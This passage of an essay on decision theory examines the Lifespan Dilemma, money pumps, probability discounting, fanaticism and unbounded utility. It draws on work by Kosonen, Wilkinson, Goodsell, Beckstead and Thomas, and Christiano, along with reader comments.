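The conflict between the two 10% gambles also makes a person exploitable. Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounting small probabilities to zero violates two axioms of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity, and makes people vulnerable to money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a situation in which someone who is otherwise rational, and can foresee every choice ahead, still ends up paying to hold on to a thing that needn't have cost them anything.

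Independence requires that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, other things equal. The 5% rule violates this. It ranks a 10% chance of $10,000 above $100 for certain. But if the person must first win a one-in-ten draw to get either, it ranks the $100 higher, because it ignores the resulting 1% chance of $10,000. A rule violates continuity if it counts a chance exactly at the threshold in full and anything lower as zero, because the slightest reduction in that chance then removes all its value.

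A dealer can make money from the failure of Independence. The person holds a ticket that pays $100 if a one-in-ten draw succeeds. The dealer says that if the draw succeeds, he will offer to swap the $100 for a 10% chance of $10,000. The person knows they would accept, so their ticket is in effect a 1% chance of $10,000, which has no value under the rule. For a dollar, the dealer will promise not to offer the swap. The ticket would then be worth about $4.26 under the rule, after the fee, so the person pays. They could have kept the original ticket without paying by refusing the swap later.

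Choosing a whole plan at the start helps here too, since the person can resolve to refuse the swap. But then, with $100 in hand, they must turn down a gamble that is worth $526 by their own rule. In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) had already treated the pump based on Independence as a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed that people need only avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney argues that when people are very uncertain about how good the world is apart from their choice, options with higher expected value often come to dominate, but that this can fail when the advantage depends on tiny probabilities. In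 each of Omega's trades, the old gamble gives a better chance of surviving the hour and the new one gives a better chance of an extremely long life. Neither dominates, so the person may stop wherever they like. They may also take every trade and then pay to return to the start, which leaves them two cents worse off than if they had never traded. To rule that out, they again need to judge the plan as well as its steps.

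### Choosing where to stop

Many commenters named a stopping point. One would stop at around a 79% chance of survival, after 12,578 trades, because going from a one-in-five to a one-in-four chance of dying soon seemed a huge change. Another chose 75%, or more probably 60%, which allows 64,538 or 287,681 trades. A third also suggested 75%, because people can feel the difference from 80%. At that point one in twenty of the person's possible future selves would strongly regret having started, and the commenter thought human brains could work with numbers like these.

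Someone asked why a person should stop at 78.5% rather than slightly lower, when the next trade brings orders of magnitude more life. The reply was that everyone's preferences are arbitrary, and that a person can either accept this or become something like a fitness maximizer and lose their humanity. Another commenter drew on the philosopher Joshua Greene's dissertation to make a similar psychological argument, that the brain's reward processes respond positively to each trade but negatively to the result. Since no hidden theory makes these reactions consistent, the commenter concluded, the person should just refuse some step.

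This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a deeper justification for liking life. It is weaker against Omega, because someone who stops still wants the next trade, for the same reasons they accepted the last one. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that probability has a well-understood numerical structure with no obvious boundary between high and low. But if the series never ends and utility has no ceiling, there is no best place to stop, since one more trade would always be better. Any stopping point is then arbitrary, and most people would prefer an arbitrary one to none.

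Another commenter left the stopping point to chance by accepting each new offer with a probability of 99.999%. Someone who follows this rule makes about 100,000 trades on average and has an overall survival probability of about 73%. The number of nines in the acceptance probability is still an arbitrary choice.

Someone who stops at 75% may also be offered a better trade. If they accept Omega's offer of tetration, they start trading again. If no lifespan would persuade them to cut their probability of survival by one part in ten billion, they are timid and face the objections to timidity.

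### Making death infinitely bad

One commenter proposed giving death within the hour a utility of minus infinity, so that no reward could make up for a greater risk of it. Others objected that people accept small risks of death for ordinary rewards, as when they cross roads. Another reader asked whether death after an enormous number of years would then also count as minus infinity, in which case every lifespan Omega offers would be infinitely bad. The proposal also leaves no way to rank the gambles by expected utility. The starting gamble already includes a 20% chance of death, so it and every later gamble have an expected utility of minus infinity.

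Another commenter thought that a large finite penalty was more realistic, and that even a 0.1% chance of dying in the next hour gets people's attention. But to block the first trade for someone with logarithmic utility, the penalty would have to exceed about a million times 10^(10^10). Omega could then overcome it by adding another ten to the tower of exponents.

A more developed argument uses the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, someone who follows the rule never risks losing everything. The commenter who raised it would probably have accepted Omega's trades as an individual, but would want an AI to refuse them on behalf of humanity, because extinction rules out any later bets. To get a definite answer, the commenter set aside the 20% of cases in which death comes anyway. The choice is then between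 a finite logarithm for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of minus infinity, so someone following the rule would refuse.

This depends on treating death in an hour as a life of zero length. An hour is about 0.0001 years, and its base-10 logarithm is about −4. A one-in-a-million chance of −4 is negligible next to the gain from the first trade, so an agent following the same rule would accept the trade on Omega's actual terms.

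### Giving up transitivity

A person can also accept every judgement along the path and reject transitivity. On this view, each gamble is better than the one before it, but the first is still better than the last. Someone who holds this view doesn't have to explain what is wrong with any particular trade.

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) describes how someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a may pay for a series of trades and finish with the item they started with. Omega's customer does this, losing two pennies a round.

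A customer who saw this coming might refuse to start. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, discuss an earlier money pump that works even on people who plan by reasoning backwards from their last choice. It assumes, implausibly, that these people would still trust their future rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz offer a simpler pump that avoids this objection.

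Two cents is a trivial loss, and the salesman helped the customer by offering a way back. If he had left after the final trade, a customer who judged each trade separately would have been stuck with a 1 in 10^1000 chance of surviving the hour. Choosing the best gamble in advance wouldn't help either, because in a circle of preferences every gamble is worse than some other.

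## Taking every trade

Some readers of *The Lifespan Dilemma* saw no reason to refuse Omega's offer. One wanted to accept quickly, before Omega changed its mind, and found the choice easier than Yudkowsky's earlier puzzle about whether torturing one person for fifty years is worse than 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye. Another could find no degree of caution that blocked the offer without leading to absurd choices elsewhere, and decided that the offer wasn't a scam, "Just highly counterintuitive".

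People who accept the end point tend to blame their discomfort on an inability to feel large numbers. Anyone can easily imagine having almost no chance of surviving the next hour, but nobody can properly imagine the lifespan they would get if they did survive. One commenter thought that people who felt the difference between 10^^3 and 10^^4 years as clearly as the difference between 5 and 6 might accept every trade, and might be right to.

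People reason badly about small probabilities. Wilkinson's 2022 *Ethics* article, *In defence of fanaticism*, cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one. But the same habit would also make Omega's trades look better than they are, so it casts doubt on the intuition that each trade is worth taking as well as on the intuition that the end result is terrible.

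Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accepted a similar chain in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, as long as the new Earths really doubled the total value. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so the expected number after 100 rounds is about 7.2, but the chance that anything survives is less than 1 in 10^29.

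### One survivor among many branches

A later comment on *The Lifespan Dilemma* credited two readers, AdeleneDawner and gwern, with a more comforting picture of the end point. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. Nearly all of a person's future selves then die within the hour, but a few are certain to live for an extremely long time, which would otherwise be only a remote possibility.

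In one version of this idea, 99 out of 100 selves die and the survivor receives a thousand times a normal lifetime's computing power. The survivor spends a tenth of it simulating all 100 selves and keeps the rest, so nobody loses. Omega's offers are large enough for this too. Giving 10^1000 dead selves 10^(10^10) years each would take 10^(10^10 + 1000) years of computing, a tiny fraction of even 10^^4 years.

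Another commenter replied that, as they understood the physics, branching divides a person's "measure", or weight, and doesn't create extra people of full weight. The LessWrong post *MWI, copies and probability* similarly reads "a probability p of an event" as "a proportion p of one's successors will experience it". A 1 in 10^1000 chance of survival then means that 1 in 10^1000 of one's successors survive. Multiplying that proportion by the utility of the long life gives the same expected utility as before. The simulated selves don't change this, because they exist only in the survivor's branch and share its weight.

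The many-branches picture does change the calculation for someone who cares only about surviving in some branch. One reader applied that attitude to an imagined scientist who pays a volunteer $1,000 a night to play Schrödinger's cat on stage, with painless poison and nobody left behind to grieve. The reader saw no reason to refuse, since they placed no value on existing in the other branches. Someone else replied that at even odds, the volunteer should accept only if the rest of their life is worth less than $1,000. Omega's method of killing also might not depend on a quantum event, and then the person could die in every branch.

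A related argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Suppose Omega makes the first offer to 1.25 million copies of the same person. On average, a million survive if they refuse, while 999,999 survive and live far longer if they accept. Losing one copy for such a gain seems reasonable. But if they accepted every offer in the first series, all 1.25 million copies would almost certainly die. It would take about 10^1000 copies to expect one survivor, and in the original dilemma Omega makes the offers to only one person.

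### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, without assuming that people should maximize expected value. He assumes that the moral value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that a gamble is better than any gamble it stochastically dominates. He then works out what someone who rejects fanaticism must accept.

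Wilkinson begins with a chain of trades like Omega's, but with lives saved instead of years lived, and accepts that a reader might reject one of the steps. He then argues from scale. Suppose saving n lives is worth n/(n + 100). A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is then better than saving five for certain. But if the numbers of lives are ten times larger, saving 50 for certain is better than a 10% chance of saving 10,000. Wilkinson thinks a change of scale shouldn't reverse a ranking, because on the total view each additional set of identical lives adds as much value as the last.

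To avoid such reversals, a theory that rejects fanaticism must say that, at some tiny probability, no payoff is better than even the smallest sure benefit. There must then be two probabilities between that probability and certainty, arbitrarily close together, such that no payoff at the lower one beats any positive payoff at the higher. Otherwise, a series of small reductions in probability, each offset by a larger payoff, would lead from the sure benefit to a better gamble at the tiny probability. A vast benefit could therefore be worse than a trivial one that is imperceptibly more likely. Tail discounting has this consequence at its threshold.

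Wilkinson's remaining arguments develop an old complaint from population ethics, that the value of having a child shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose one option saves a life for certain, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number of people. Someone who rejects fanaticism might say the gamble isn't better, however large the number. Suppose we are also uncertain about the value of everything that happened in the past, which neither option affects. This uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and its scale is at least a billion lives.

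The safe option helps to reach a given target total of value only if the past falls short of it by no more than one life. The probability curve for the past's value is so wide that a shortfall in this narrow range is very unlikely. If the prize is large enough, the gamble adds a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the target in all the cases where the past falls short. Wilkinson shows that this can give the gamble better odds at every target, so it is the better option by stochastic dominance, though it wasn't without the uncertainty about the past.

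The person could remove the uncertainty by studying history, for example that of the ancient Indus Valley. But if a known past makes no difference to the ranking, they can already predict that they will stop preferring the gamble whatever they find. Wilkinson thinks that preferring the gamble until then is more absurd than fanaticism. Letting a known past affect the ranking would avoid this, but the value of saving people today would then depend on how ancient lives went.

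These arguments offer less support to someone considering Omega's trades. Uncertainty about ancient lives makes the world's total value uncertain, but nobody is comparably uncertain about the years they have already lived. Wilkinson also discusses the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once and can't average their luck over a long run of gambles. Wilkinson grants that this seems a good reason to reject fanatical choices about one's own life, but replies that many people make moral decisions, so enough fanatical gambles will eventually succeed to benefit the world as a whole.

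### Other reasons to accept

In the doctoral dissertation *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) defends unbounded utility more directly. Suppose 1,000 groups of ten people will all die without help. One option saves one person in each group for certain. The other saves everyone if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. For any single group, an even chance of saving ten seems better than saving one for certain. But if the value of saving lives is bounded and 1,000 lives is already close to the bound, saving 1,000 people for certain is better than an even chance of saving all 10,000. The first option is then better overall, even though the second seems better for each group. Goodsell finds it bizarre that saving ten times as many people should stop mattering much once the numbers are large.

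He doesn't need value to be proportional to the number of people. If value grows only with the square root of that number, so that a hundred times as many happy lives are ten times as good, it is still unbounded. The same is true if value grows with the square root of a happy life's length.

Even people who think utility is probably bounded may have to take the trades. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is true and handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility. This person also prefers one option to another whenever every theory they take seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. If any of these is unbounded, so is the sum.

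Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.999 to L/(L + 100) and 0.001 to the base-10 logarithm of L. At Omega's starting lifespan, the bounded part contributes less than 1 and the logarithm contributes ten million, so the person accepts the whole first series. They could avoid this by following only the theory they think most likely, but they would then ignore the others even when that theory is indifferent. Beckstead and Thomas leave open whether the result is a reason to be reckless or a reason not to treat moral uncertainty this way.

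### A gamble better than all its prizes

The costs of recklessness go beyond the likely death at the end of Omega's series. The best-known problem for unbounded utility is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 units of utility if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and 2^n if it takes n. Each possible prize adds the same amount to the expected utility:

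1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Adding one unit to every prize clearly improves the gamble, but its expected utility is infinite either way, so expected utility doesn't rank the improved version higher. If every other prize becomes a loss of the same size, the running total switches between −1 and 0 forever, so the gamble has no expected utility.

Unlike a St Petersburg gamble, each of Omega's gambles has only two outcomes and a finite expected utility, and the series needs only finitely many trades. A person can therefore reject St Petersburg gambles as impossible and still face the lifespan dilemma.

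However, Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads someone who accepts infinite gambles to a similar problem, even without expected utility. A reckless person would give up any lifespan x₀ for an even chance of some longer life x₁. They would give up x₁ for a 1/4 chance of some x₂, then x₂ for a 1/8 chance of some x₃, and so on. These lifespans can be combined into one gamble with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, and in general a 1/2^n chance of xₙ.

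This gamble is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of xₙ with nothing otherwise, because it offers that chance and other prizes too. The person prefers that chance to xₙ₋₁ for certain. This holds for every n, so the whole gamble is better than any lifespan it could deliver. Someone with two such gambles, settled by separate coins, would want to exchange the first for the second as soon as they learned the first one's result, whatever it was.

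Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to recklessness. A reckless person must either accept that a gamble can be better than each of its outcomes or deny that one gamble is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every case. The timid theories they examine avoid this problem.

### Any chance of living forever

A reckless person would give up any finite life for a tiny chance of some much longer finite life. An endless life would be better still, so they should also give up any finite life for the same tiny chance of living forever. They would refuse a gamble on any particular finite prize if the odds were bad enough, but they should accept any chance above zero of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. They show that, given one more plausible principle about comparing gambles case by case, any increase in the chance of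 an infinite payoff outweighs any finite benefit.

This could lead someone to refuse Omega's trades. Yudkowsky's salesman says he can't offer real immortality. One commenter, in a post they later retracted, objected that the person might have had a one-in-a-million chance of it before Omega arrived. If accepting a finite lifespan gives up even a much smaller chance than that, a reckless person who considers immortality infinitely good should turn down every trade Omega offers.

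Beckstead and Thomas suggest that infinity obsession might not change many decisions in ordinary life, because whatever helps civilization survive and flourish may also give it the best chance of achieving something infinitely good. But the reasons for those decisions would change. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to provide infinite value, and the suffering caused by lung cancer would hardly matter. They also imagine a future society that is almost certain infinite value is impossible. If its members were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and would continue as long as any doubt remained.

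### Two tickets that can't be ranked consistently

Unbounded utility can also produce a contradiction. Goodsell describes two St Petersburg tickets that depend on the same series of coin tosses. Ticket A counts from the first toss, and Ticket B counts from the second. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good.

Now suppose the holder learns that B will pay 2^n. If the first toss was tails, A pays 2, and if it was heads, A pays 2^(n+1). A's average payout is 2^n + 1, one unit more than B pays. The same is true for every n, so A seems better than B even before the holder learns anything. To reach this conclusion, the holder must assume that if one gamble is better in each of infinitely many possible cases, it is better overall. Goodsell calls this principle Countable Sure-Thing.

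Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, posted on LessWrong in February 2022, gives a compact proof of a similar conflict. It has three conditions:

- No two gambles are each better than the other.
- There is a poor outcome X₀ and an endless sequence of better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which an even chance of the next outcome or X₀ is always better than having the current one for certain.
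- Replacing parts of a gamble with better ones improves the gamble, even if there are infinitely many replacements.

Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of X₁, a 1/4 chance of X₂, a 1/8 chance of X₃ and so on. If each outcome is replaced with an even chance of the next one or X₀, the new gamble is better than the original by the third condition. But in total, the new gamble gives a 1/2 chance of X₀, a 1/4 chance of X₂, a 1/8 chance of X₃ and so on. This is the original gamble with X₀ in place of X₁, so it is also worse.

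A dealer can also use Goodsell's tickets as a money pump. Suppose someone holds A, and the dealer offers to swap it for B plus a tenth of a unit of utility. The holder accepts, since the tickets are equally good. The dealer then reveals how much utility B will yield. Whatever the amount, A is now worth one unit more than B on average, so the holder returns B and the tenth of a unit, and gives up another half unit, to get A back. They end up with their original ticket and half a unit less. A holder who plans ahead can refuse the first swap, but then they must turn down an offer they rank above A.

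### Keeping unbounded utility

One reply is that expected utility need only apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Goodsell includes this restricted version, Simple Expected Utility Theory, in almost all the theories he considers. It still implies that someone whose utility grows fast enough should take each of Omega's trades, but it doesn't settle the value of the two St Petersburg tickets.

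The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that nobody can offer a real St Petersburg gamble, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that the bank needn't be certain to pay. A gamble can lack a finite expected utility even if payment becomes less likely as the prize grows, as long as the probability falls slowly enough. He also doubts that decision theory should depend on physics to rule such gambles out.

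Goodsell's own theory keeps unbounded utility, stochastic dominance and the principle that any two gambles can be compared. It gives up Countable Sure-Thing but keeps the ordinary version, which lets people ignore a case in which two gambles are equally good. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent, so a person can take all of Omega's trades without contradicting themselves. The dealer's scheme still works on this person, though, because they rank A and B as equal but prefer A after learning any possible result for B. Goodsell treats such cases as a surprising but perhaps tolerable consequence of reasoning about infinity.

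The two tickets are also a good reply to Wilkinson's objection that people who reject fanaticism will sometimes hold a preference they know any further information would overturn. People with unbounded utility who rank equal odds equally have much the same problem with A and B. Goodsell quotes Jeff Russell's 2021 paper *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, which concludes that arguments for fanaticism lose much of their appeal once their general principles are restricted to avoid contradictions. Wilkinson's opponents still have to explain why a choice should depend on uncertainty about ancient history, but his own side can't claim to follow the principle behind his objection without exception.

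Others have tried to give infinite gambles more precise values. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. A St Petersburg gamble with an extra unit in every prize can then be worth more than the original, whereas ordinary expected utility doesn't distinguish the two. The original gamble is still worth more than any of its finite prizes.

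None of these proposals gives someone with unbounded utility a reason to stop before the end of Omega's first series. If the series had no end, accepting every trade would be a mistake even for them, because their survival probability would approach zero, leaving them no chance of receiving any of the lifespans they had accepted.
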